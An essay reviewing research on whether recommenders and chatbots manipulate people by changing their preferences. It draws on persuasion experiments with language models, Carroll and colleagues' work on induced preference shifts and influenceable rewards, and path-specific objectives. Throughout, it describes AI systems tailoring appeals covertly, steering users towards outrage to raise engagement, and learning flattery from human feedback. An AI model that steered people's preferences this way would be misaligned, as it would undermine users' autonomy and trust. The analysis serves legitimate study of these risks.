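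Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies that found little evidence that YouTube's algorithm creates filter bubbles, in which people see more and more of what they already agree with. These findings count against the popular idea that the algorithm radicalises people, but they concern what it shows people more than how their preferences change. A varied feed could still change what someone likes.

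Another experiment on X tested one kind of content instead of the whole algorithm. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, studied 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and browser software to move these posts up or down in participants' feeds without the platform's help. According to Science Media Centre Spain (2025), polarisation changed in line with how much of this content people saw, in contrast to the earlier findings on Facebook and Instagram.

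Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation. This doesn't contradict the result from Piccardi and colleagues, who changed how many hostile posts people saw, whereas Gauthier and colleagues compared two complete feeds that differed in many ways. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment shows that the order of posts *can* affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's own algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would.

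The field experiments also don't show why X's algorithm favours the posts that changed people's opinions. It may have learned that conservative posts get more clicks from people whose opinions stay the same, with the change in opinion as a side effect. The company's owners may have wanted such posts to appear, although an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. Or the algorithm may have learned that changing people's opinions makes them easier to engage later. Only in this last case would it be tampering with its users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense. Their evidence for such tampering, like that of Krueger and Williams and their colleagues, comes from simulated users.

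To test for tampering directly, someone would have to retrain X's algorithm on users whose opinions could not change, which outside researchers cannot do. They could instead look for the pattern from the simulation, in which a recommender keeps showing people posts they rarely click on and their clicks on other posts then rise. A recommender still learning what someone likes will also show them some posts they rarely click on, so the pattern would be suspicious mainly if it continued after the recommender had plenty of time to learn.

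## Why does steering through preferences escape the definition?

An AI system can find out what someone already likes and tailor its appeal to that, or it can change what they like so that they later do what earns it reward. Suppose a travel company rewards its chatbot for selling weekends in Rome. The chatbot might describe the city's bars to a sociable customer, or it might send her pictures of city breaks for a year, until she prefers such trips to the camping holidays she used to take. The description changes little about her except one purchase. The pictures change her more, but when she books, she is doing what she wants. The covert-intent definition has difficulty with both cases, for different reasons.

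### Choosing the appeal that suits the person

Advertisers have long matched their messages to types of customer, but people had to write each version. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could do the writing. They had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write advertisements and appeals for people with particular personalities, motivations or moral outlooks. Of the 33 effects they tested, 20 were statistically significant in the expected direction.

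Their most realistic experiment involved 297 people whose personality scores they already had from earlier studies. ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement for a weekend in Rome that suited their most extreme trait. Someone who scored low on conscientiousness, for instance, might read that schedules and plans didn't matter. People who saw a tailored advertisement first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one first. The same approach made no significant difference for Nike trainers, and nobody paid for anything in the experiment.

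In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each had a short online debate with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when two people debated without it. GPT-4 did not significantly outperform people when it lacked the information, and human debaters did not detectably benefit from having it. The 81.2% estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%), and the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal information was only just significant (P = 0.04).

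*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a far larger study, found a much smaller effect. Its experiments involved 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked to a language model that tried to change their opinion on a political issue. Some of the models had the person's original opinion and reasons, and some also had demographic data. On average, tailoring to this information added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence made more difference, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

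These results may conflict partly because the researchers compared different things. Most of Matz and colleagues' tests compared messages that matched a reader with messages meant for a different type of person, so they can't show whether a good match helps or a bad match hurts. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one of its two experiments. Researchers also tailor different things. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) separates adapting a chatbot's style to a user's personality from adapting its arguments to the user's background and values, and says the evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive is mixed.

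A null result also applies only to the method that produced it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) acknowledge this limit in their own earlier experiment, which found no benefit from tailoring political messages to people's demographics. They had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected other researchers to find some benefit.

Later work has found that tailoring can even backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people a made-up story about a city's flood barriers and an expert recommendation. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. Some participants got explanations built around their job, studies or hobbies, and some got a warm tone with praise and emojis. Tailoring and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive than a plain, neutral version,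 and combining them did no better than using neither. But the assistant told people that its tailored replies were based on their background, which is clumsier than a skilled salesperson would be.

A model can also be very persuasive using the same strategy with everybody. In an experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was told to give people concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. It raised the share of a £1 bonus that people gave to charity by 14.7 percentage points more than professional canvassers did.

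On this evidence, tailoring is probably not the main way AI influences political opinions. It may matter more for questions of taste, such as where to go for a weekend, but the evidence for this is mostly what people said they would pay.

### Is tailoring enough for manipulation?

The covert-intent definition counts a change in behaviour as a change in the person, and advertisements are meant to change behaviour. Whether a tailored advertisement is manipulative therefore depends on whether it is covert. The customer who reads an advertisement for a trip to Rome without schedules knows that somebody wants to sell her the trip, but she probably doesn't know that ChatGPT wrote it that way because she once described herself as disorganised in a questionnaire.

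Telling her might not make much difference. In an experiment with iPhone advertisements, Matz and colleagues told some of their 471 participants that an AI had written the advertisements, and others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither notice detectably changed how strongly people preferred the versions that matched their own personalities. By contrast, the chatbot with harmful hidden goals lost most of its effect when labels exposed its tactics. The advertising result suggests that a company could disclose its tailoring, escape the covert-intent definition and keep most of the benefit. The notice was fairly mild, though, compared with telling someone that she is seeing an advertisement because she is lonely.

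Some tailoring uses information that people don't know they are giving. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people talk to a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that could measure their heart rate and pupils. The chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations it received these measurements and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the measurements. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adapting chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across the whole study, people moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations when it had the measurements, and in 12 of 46 when it didn't.

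After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the difference in ratings fell to 0.33 points. This looks like evidence that the adaptation depended on secrecy, but the disclosure always came halfway through, so people may have been getting tired of the chatbot. The shift in opinions did not clearly shrink. The extra instructions about tone may also have had some effect regardless of the measurements. The study is small, but the adaptation it describes is a good candidate for covert influence, since people can't see their own pupils widen or what a chatbot does in response.

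Hidden tailoring can still be harmless. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that some people want a short definition and others want a long explanation with examples. A chatbot that works out which kind of person it is talking to, without saying so, is probably being helpful. It helps to ask who started the change. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes "customisation", in which users choose the settings themselves, from changes that the system makes. Customisation is usually more transparent, but it takes time and knowledge that many users lack, so a rule that allowed only customisation would make many products worse.

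What the tailoring appeals to seems to matter more. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of someone who tries to stop a traveller from boarding a plane by telling her, truthfully, about recent crashes. Suppose a chatbot does this because it has learned that she is afraid of flying. It has used a preference she already had and said nothing false. If it had instead told her about a severe storm on her route, it would have appealed to the same fear but also given her a good reason to wait. The messages are equally tailored, and the chatbot could send either with the same aim, but only the one about crashes exploits a weakness. The older definition by Susser and colleagues includes exploiting a weakness, and the covert-intent definition leaves it out.

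### When the behaviour comes years later

A system can change people's preferences before it changes their behaviour. Suppose a bank gives 1,000 students a budgeting assistant that makes borrowing seem normal, and another 1,000 students get no assistant. In the first year, 20 students in each group take out a loan for something they don't need. By the third year, 90 students with the assistant have done so, compared with 50 without it. A researcher who counted loans after one year would find no effect, although the assistant had already changed how students felt about debt.

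The covert-intent definition covers this in principle, because it applies to any change in a person. In practice, people looking for manipulation tend to look for something the victim did. The longer the delay, the harder it is to connect the loan to the assistant, since the students have also graduated, moved house and watched their friends buy cars. Most persuasion experiments avoid this problem by asking people what they think right after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained. This shows that a short conversation can have a lasting effect on opinions, but a month is much shorter than the delay in the bank's case.

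The delay also affects intent. If the bank trains its assistant on a month of students' ratings, a loan in the third year can't affect the reward, so the assistant can't be pursuing that loan. Training on the profit from each customer over ten years would let the assistant learn that making customers more relaxed about debt increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues note that several large platforms seem to be considering a move to long-term measures of success, partly to reduce clickbait. They warn that this could allow slower forms of manipulation that are harder to detect.

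### A want that feels like one's own

Covertness is hard to apply because the user sees everything the system shows her. Ana, whose video app turned her from cooking towards outrage, saw every video it used to do so. No single video contained a trick to label, because the effect came from watching them for several days in a row. She may also have known that the company wanted her to keep watching.

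She didn't know that her taste was changing. If that is enough to make the influence covert, many ordinary influences are covert too. Few people could explain how they came to like coffee, or how much the café near their first job had to do with it. If it isn't enough, an app can change someone's taste without being covert, provided she knows roughly what the app is for. Carroll and colleagues suggest that many AI systems may already count as covert simply because people understand so little about how they work. If so, covertness would be of little use in distinguishing manipulative recommenders from other recommenders.

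Discovering an influence also helps less when it has changed a preference than when it has changed a belief. If a chatbot falsely tells a man that his train has been cancelled, he can check the timetable and drop the belief. He can't check a liking for outrage videos in the same way. Susser and colleagues argue that people who discover an influence can take it into account in their decisions, which works well if they discover it before deciding. If someone tells Ana the truth on day 21, she has a reason to distrust her new taste, but she still has it and will rely on it when deciding whether to do anything about it.

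People's attitudes can also change without any tailoring or hidden tactic. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had information from a survey, while others knew nothing about the person. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how close people felt to the chatbot and how competent and useful they found it. The researchers also found that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people. Such a change could matter a lot to someone's life, even though the transcripts might contain nothing that looks like an attempt to cause it.

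### "It gives people what they want"

A company accused of manipulating Ana can say that it showed her what she wanted. From day six this is true, because a system that served only her current taste would also show her outrage. On those 15 of the 20 days, the viewing log is equally consistent with good service and with a plan to change her.

The evidence against the company comes from the first five days, when the app showed Ana videos she liked less. But the company could reply that it was testing whether she liked something new, as any recommender must. Real cases would probably be even less clear, because most people's tastes drift, whereas Ana's changes all at once. A real app might give up a few seconds of viewing now and then and never have a run of bad days for an auditor to notice.

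The defence also assumes that viewing shows what people want, but *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out that someone may watch a video only because it caught her eye. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion post on the OECD's AI policy website, notes that when a person behaves in a certain way after an algorithm acts, the algorithm may have given her useful information, briefly changed her mood or changed her preferences. Finding out which of these happened takes much more research.

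But better measurement would not fully answer the defence. Suppose the company interviewed Ana on day 20 and she said, after careful thought, that she loved outrage videos. She would be telling the truth. The claim that the app gives her what she wants would then be true of the preferences she developed by using it, but not of those she had when she installed it.

### Ends, means and side effects

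Whether the covert-intent definition covers a preference change depends on the role that change plays in the system's choices. The table compares the possible cases with one where the system only uses an existing preference.

| What happens to the preference | Example | Does the system act as if it intended to change it? | Does the definition apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system uses it | A chatbot describes Rome's bars to a sociable customer | No | Only to the change in behaviour, if covert |
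| The system changes it as an end | A campaign rewards a chatbot whenever a voter comes to favour its policy | Yes | Yes, if covert |
| The system changes it as a means | An app turns Ana towards outrage to increase her total viewing | Yes | Yes, if covert |
| The system changes it as a side effect | An app that maximises each day's viewing shows Ana outrage at random, and her taste changes | No | No |

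Change as an end is the easiest kind to identify, because the reward describes it. Hackenburg and colleagues built something close to this. They trained a model to predict how far each possible reply would shift someone's opinion, then had chatbots generate at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one predicted to shift it most. This added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of the open-source models they tested.

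A change in users' tastes is harder to detect when it is a means to a reward, because the reward is based only on viewing or clicks. The tests that block or guarantee a change in taste are meant for this case, and they can work if an auditor is able to run them.

A definition of manipulation based on intent doesn't cover side effects. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how systems should handle changing preferences, notes that interacting with a system can change what people want, either intentionally or as a by-product of optimisation. A user can end up with the same taste either way. Nobody has established which kind of change is more common, but if by-products are, the definition leaves out most of what worries people about recommenders.

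The term "side effect" can mislead here because it depends on whose purposes one has in mind. Carroll and colleagues describe their work as an attempt to characterise unwanted side effects on people's minds, although intent is one of their main concepts. This is consistent if they mean side effects of what the designers wanted. The company's staff only wanted longer viewing, so the change in Ana was a side effect of their aims, even though it was the system's means of maximising her 20-day total.

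### Protecting preferences as well as behaviour

The June 2023 draft of the European Union's AI Act was concerned with AI systems that distort people's *behaviour*. In their recommendations on the Act, Franklin and colleagues propose that it also prohibit systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" people's preferences.

They argue that lawmakers who care only about behaviour still need to protect preferences, because preferences and behaviour influence each other. They also argue that if a system distorts a preference long before the harmful behaviour follows, a law about behaviour would not apply in the meantime, so a company could influence what people want for years without breaking it.

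In the bank's case, this would let an investigator act in the first year. She could survey both groups of students about debt and compare their answers, without waiting for the loans. Under the proposal, a change in what someone wants may also matter even if it never leads to a harmful act.

Adding the word "preferences" helps the covert-intent definition less, because that definition already covers any change in a person. The addition makes it clearer what to look for, but doesn't show whether the system intended the change or whether the student was unaware of it. The word "purposefully" also keeps the requirement of intent, so an app that changed Ana's taste as a side effect would still not be covered.

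### Software that orders maths exercises

The main objection is that the proposal covers too much. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that orders a pupil's maths exercises so that she learns more. Such software has an incentive to change what the pupil believes, and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. If changes to preferences also count, the software comes under suspicion of manipulation for another good result, because a pupil who starts to solve problems she used to fail may begin to like maths.

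The same goes for a music service that introduces a listener to jazz, or a language app that makes its users want to visit Portugal. Some researchers accept this result and treat all intentional influence on users as manipulative, even if it does no harm. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many are valuable because of that influence. They add that a person can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get her to learn more maths.

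Franklin and colleagues could reply that they only want to prohibit manipulating or distorting preferences, and that a maths tutor does neither. They are surely right about the tutor, but "manipulate" is the word being defined, and "distort" implies an undistorted state to compare with. The definition must therefore rely on its other conditions, intent and covertness, to distinguish manipulation from influence like the tutor's.

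Requiring intent makes the problem worse. If the pupil were certain to master fractions whatever order the exercises came in, the software would have no reason to choose this order, so by the usual test it intends to change her. Its intent is clearer than that of most video feeds, whose effects on taste may be accidental. A rule against intended changes in preference would therefore apply most clearly to the tutor, the stop-smoking app and the meditation course, and might not cover the feed.

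Requiring covertness can help more, but that depends on what has to be hidden. The pupil knows that the software is supposed to teach her maths. She doesn't know why it gave her a pizza problem before a decimal, and she might learn less if it stopped to explain. If an influence is covert whenever people don't understand how it works, the tutor's influence is covert. If it is covert only when people don't know its purpose, the tutor's influence is not covert, but neither is that of any feed whose settings include the line "We choose videos to keep you watching, and this may change what you enjoy."

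One middle option is to require companies to tell users which of their preferences a system is likely to change, and in what direction. This would allow the tutor, but few people would install the feed if they were told it would make them enjoy being angry. However, a company can only disclose changes it knows about, and a system may have learned to make changes that its engineers never looked for.

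A request from the user is better evidence that an influence is acceptable than a notice from the company. If a woman asks a fitness app to make her enjoy running, the app intends to change what she likes, and she may have no idea how it does so, but it is hard to call this manipulation. Her request doesn't cover every method. If the app gets her running by making her ashamed of the days she misses, it may be using a method she never agreed to. The timing of a request also matters. If the video app had asked Ana on the first day whether she wanted to spend her evenings watching outrage videos, she would probably have said no, but by day 20 she might well say yes.

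## Which changes to a person's preferences count as manipulation?

Deciding whether the app manipulated Ana means choosing between what she would have said about outrage videos on day one and on day 20, or finding a test that relies on neither answer. Researchers have proposed standards based on how the change in a person's taste compares with what would have happened anyway, on the person's own preferences, on how the change came about, or on how large it was.

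The simplest standard treats any significant change in preferences as manipulation. It is easy to apply because nobody has to judge whether the new preference is better than the old one. But it treats a maths tutor who gets a student to enjoy the subject the same as a feed that gives its users a taste for outrage. It also misses systems that stop people's preferences from changing. Suppose a music app detects that a listener is growing bored with pop and hides the jazz she might have moved on to. Her taste stays the same, so the standard doesn't count this as manipulation, even though the app has interfered with what she would have come to like.

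### Comparing the change with a natural shift

A fairer test counts only the change that the system adds to the natural shift. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate this added change before a company releases a new recommender.

The researchers start with records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. They train a neural network on these records to infer what a user currently likes and predict how that will change. The records don't include preferences, so the researchers have to assume how people with given preferences choose from a list. They then simulate the user's future one step at a time. The new recommender offers a list, the simulated user picks an item, and the network updates its estimate of her preferences before the next list.

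To measure how far a recommender moves someone from her natural path, they value everything she chooses twice, once by the preferences she has developed while using it and once by those she would have had without it. The difference between the two values is the distance between the two paths. Suppose Ana's taste would have stayed the same without the app. Twenty days of outrage are worth 255 minutes by the taste she develops and 120 by her natural taste, so the distance is 135. Cooking videos are worth 200 minutes by either taste, so their distance is zero.

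Carroll and colleagues also use these valuations in training, rewarding the recommender for the sum of engagement, the value of the user's choices judged by her natural preferences, and their value judged by her initial preferences. If the three terms are weighted equally, Ana's app would score 600 for cooking throughout and 495 for outrage throughout, so it would no longer gain by changing her preferences.

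They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Some tastes made these users' choices more predictable, and so made them easier to engage. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove most users towards the same taste, and one that maximised immediate engagement did so to a lesser degree. Adding the penalty kept users much closer to their natural paths. The combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on their network's predictions instead of on the simulated users. This matters because a company could not safely experiment on real people this way.

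Carroll and colleagues describe an engagement loss of almost 30% as slight, but many companies would not accept it. They also trained the penalised recommender to maximise the combined score, so the increase in that score shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off.

### What does "without the system" mean?

Carroll and colleagues would like to know how people's preferences would develop if those people could see and understand all the available content and had full control over their own development. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers instead use a recommender that picks items at random.

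However, a random feed changes people too. Suppose five outrage videos are enough to change Ana's taste, even if she watches them on scattered days. A feed that picked at random between cooking and outrage would show her five outrage videos in about ten days. Her "natural" taste would be her original one for ten days and the new one for the next ten. By that taste, outrage throughout is worth 210 minutes and cooking throughout 140. The distance from her natural path would be 45 for outrage and 60 for cooking, so an auditor who used this baseline would be more suspicious of the cooking feed, even though it left her taste unchanged.

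Another option is to imagine the app switched off. But Ana might well spend her evenings on a rival app instead. If that app would also have turned her towards outrage, her taste would have changed anyway, and each company could use the other as its excuse. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, assume that the system can simply do nothing, but acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. They argue that designers should be more cautious about influence where defining it is especially hard.

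Even a perfect estimate of the natural shift would not show that the shift was good. Some people want to change in ways they wouldn't manage alone. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. If a recipe app taught him to enjoy them, his preferences would change in a way they wouldn't have naturally, and he would be grateful.

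One of the 2022 paper's authors concedes this drawback in a comment on an online essay, *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, but argues that judging a system by people's natural preferences at least guarantees that its effects are not arbitrarily bad. That claim seems too strong. In an example that the 2024 paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but will pursue it only if an AI assistant motivates him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. He would keep the ambition without the assistant, so a system that served his natural preferences would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he was.

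### Protecting a delicate part of the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the system's incentive to change people. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if the state it should be in is hard to specify and deliberately changing it can easily cause harm. Political beliefs may be an example, since few people would want an engineer to specify which beliefs a news feed should encourage, and a feed that deliberately changed beliefs could do a lot of damage.

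Their method starts from a causal influence diagram. They remove the arrows that lead from the system's actions to the delicate part, then calculate the reward as if that part had followed some default course. If Ana's taste is delicate and the default is that it doesn't change, a plan to show her 20 days of outrage scores 120 minutes and a plan to show her 20 days of cooking scores 200, so her app shows her cooking.

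In a small test of the idea, an agent earns 10 points for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts and 1 point for arriving late. A person blocks the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into the river and take the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way round. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, Ana's app would not try to change her taste, but if her friends had already got her to like outrage, the app could show it to her.

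Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where users grow more interested in whatever they see at the top. Treating users' interests as delicate made them drift more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already cope with influences from many directions, but say stability is hard to prove. If the posts a man finds most interesting also happen to radicalise him, a feed can radicalise him just by showing him those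 posts. The method removes the intention to change people, in the sense of the guarantee test, but not the side effects, so it has the same gap as the covert-intent definition.

Someone also has to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. On the news site, they treated users' interests as delicate but considered it fine for the recommender to build loyalty through good service. For a companion app, the user's attachment to the app may need the most protection.

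### Whose preferences, and when?

One could instead judge the change by the person's own preferences, but these may differ before and after it. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food, so it cannot obey both requests.

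Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases with a dynamic-reward model. Standard reinforcement learning uses a single reward function, which gives each outcome a fixed score. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which includes whatever affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change *θ* as well as the outside world, and each value of *θ* has its own reward function. The same outrage video can therefore be worth 6 minutes or 15, depending on Ana's state when she evaluates it.

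Let *R*(*θ*, *a*) be the value that a person in state *θ* places on the system's action *a*, and let *H* be the end of the period. The table treats minutes as a measure of how much Ana values a video.

| Whose evaluation counts | Add up, over all days *t* | Cooking throughout | Outrage throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana with her initial taste | *R*(*θ*(0), *a*(*t*)) | **200** | 120 |
| Ana with her taste at each moment | *R*(*θ*(*t*), *a*(*t*)) | 200 | **255** |
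| Ana with the final taste each feed produces | *R*(*θ*(*H*), *a*(*t*)) | 200 | **300** |

Outrage scores 300 in the last row because Ana, looking back on day 20, values every outrage video at 15 minutes, even the early ones she watched for only 6 minutes.

Judging each experience by the preferences a person has at the time gives a system a reason to change those preferences whenever the later gains exceed the early losses. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two possible cognitive states, this incentive always arises over a long enough period if the new state allows a higher average reward. The approach still seems natural, since the person having an experience knows what it is like, and it is roughly what recommenders do when their developers train them to maximise total engagement.

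People often understand things better afterwards, which is a reason to rely on their later judgement. But if only the final evaluation counts, a system can ignore every earlier objection, provided it wins the person over by the end. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this standard, because people judge a chatbot's reply after reading it. This would help explain flattery, which can make people rate a reply more highly without making it a better answer.

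A system that counts only people's initial preferences gains nothing from satisfying new ones, but it can trap people in the old ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers train it on the preferences of a user called Charlie, who currently approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, even though Charlie might have come to question them. A system that ignores new preferences can also still create them, as when Derek's initial ambition leads the assistant to turn him into an unhappy poet.

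Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate this kind of trap for a whole society. Each person has an AI assistant with a model of that person's values. The simulation assumes that using the assistant pulls the person's values towards the model, and doesn't test whether real assistants do this. If the model is slow to update, it pulls people back towards what they used to value. A model that moves a tenth of the way towards someone's current values at each step, for example, takes seven steps to close half the gap. In the simulation, strong, static alignment can prevent people from adapting when circumstances change.

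Another option is to give some weight to both the old and the new preferences. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. A simple version for Ana would combine her original taste, which scores cooking 200 and outrage 120, with her changed taste, which scores cooking 80 and outrage 300. Outrage scores higher overall unless her original taste gets more than about 73% of the weight. Somebody must choose the weights, and a taste that a company created for profit may not deserve any.

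In all, Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what a well-behaved system should maximise. Besides the three in the table, they consider:

- the preferences the person would have had naturally;
- the preferences of the moment, with a ban on any departure from the natural path;
- immediate reward only;
- one set of preferences that somebody has declared correct;
- a rule that the system must be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

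"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight notions of AI alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. For example, a system that maximises immediate reward may serve clickbait, because it ignores the later loss of trust.

The last rule on the list is the most original. It permits influence only if all of the person's possible selves would accept the result. If doing nothing means leaving Ana with a cooking feed, every day of outrage makes her worse off by her original taste, so only the cooking feed passes. But if doing nothing means a blank screen, which counts as zero minutes watched, both feeds pass, because she would watch some of either feed with either taste. In several of Carroll and colleagues' examples, only a system that does nothing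 passes.

### Asking people what they want to want

Ashton and Franklin argue that no analysis of causes can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. The system also has to learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. These can concern current tastes, future tastes or how tastes change. A woman may wish she didn't enjoy bunker videos. A man who hates exercise may want to enjoy it one day. A student may be happy to develop new tastes by exploring, but object to an app that changes her tastes without her permission.

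Ashton and Franklin add that a person may not want to lose a guilty pleasure. A system that weaned the woman off bunker videos because she felt guilty about them might also be acting against her wishes.

One proposal is that a recommender that could predict how an item would affect a user's preferences should ask for consent before showing it. Film classification works a little like this, because it warns people what a film contains and lets them avoid it. A recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who had watched a few 1970s musicals could then reply that this was a one-off, and the system would not treat it as a new taste.

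This standard works well for the mushroom app and for a fitness app whose user has asked to enjoy running. It works less well when people have no opinion about a change, which must be common. Few people who install a video app have thought about whether they want to become interested in survival bunkers.

A harder problem is that systems may be able to change meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin say that these are usually more stable than ordinary preferences. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not her wish to be healthy. But they acknowledge that a recommender could change the meta-preferences first and then change the preferences with the user's approval. Ana's app might begin with videos claiming that only angry people are paying attention. Once she wanted to be one of those people, she would approve of the outrage. Ashton and Franklin leave open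 how easy this would be. Appealing to what she wants her meta-preferences to be would not solve the problem, because a system might be able to change that too.

An auditor could avoid this problem by relying on what Ana said before she used the app. But then Ana could never change her mind about what kind of person to be, which was also the problem in Alice's case.

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* includes a test of later endorsement, in which people judge the whole course of events by the preferences they have at the end. The test makes sense for someone who hated practising scales and is now glad to play the piano. For Ana, it gives the same result as the last row of the table, because the app shaped the preferences she judges by. Kanwal and Tran therefore make endorsement one of several requirements. They also require, among other things, that the system not worsen people's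 factual errors and that it limit how far it moves their preferences.

The test would be more informative if Ana first spent a few weeks away from the app and was told how she came to like outrage. If she then felt manipulated, that would be good evidence against the app. If she didn't, that would be weaker evidence in its favour, since her new taste might have survived the break.

### How the change came about

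*Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* focuses on the process that produced a new preference rather than on the preference itself. The essay treats a change as illegitimate if something significantly impedes the person's ability to direct it and correct its course. It argues that users of recommender systems have no meaningful part in how their values change. The order of the recommendations makes it harder for them to go in another direction, and some content is compelling in the moment whether or not it relates to what they value.

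This standard covers side effects, which is an advantage over the covert-intent definition. In one of the essay's examples, an AI assistant gets better at predicting what its user wants to eat because he has gradually stopped asking for anything but burgers and fries. Even if the assistant didn't intend this, the user has lost some control over his tastes, and they are narrower than before.

Under a stricter version, a change would pass only if it came about through reasons. A chatbot that persuades a man to give up smoking by explaining what it does to his lungs would pass, while one that repeatedly paired cigarettes with revolting pictures would not. This fits the idea that manipulation bypasses people's judgement, but many good changes don't begin with reasons either. Kanwal and Tran mention Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desire through habit. Most people who love music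 heard a lot of it before they could say why it was worth hearing. The essay allows for such cases with "proleptic" reasons, which anticipate a value that someone does not fully hold yet. A student who joins a choir because she hopes to learn to love choral music has a reason of this kind, but Ana did not, because she wasn't hoping to learn to love outrage.

A chatbot can also choose true reasons that exploit a weakness, as in the case of the nervous traveller and the plane crashes.

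The ability to correct course seems easier to test, because an auditor could check whether the app has a working button that resets its recommendations. But Ana won't press it on day 20, because she likes what she is getting. If her ability to correct the change depends on wanting to, the app has reduced that ability even though the button still works. The test is more useful early on, when an auditor can see whether people who dislike where their feed is heading manage to redirect it.

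### Telling a considered change from noise

A standard that favours considered changes needs a way to recognise them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, show how difficult this is even when nobody is trying to influence anyone. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including how many years of life each patient would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 choices, six of which came up twice in every session.

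The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were less consistent when more considerations pulled in opposite directions. People with longer average response times were also slightly less consistent, even after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of the case.

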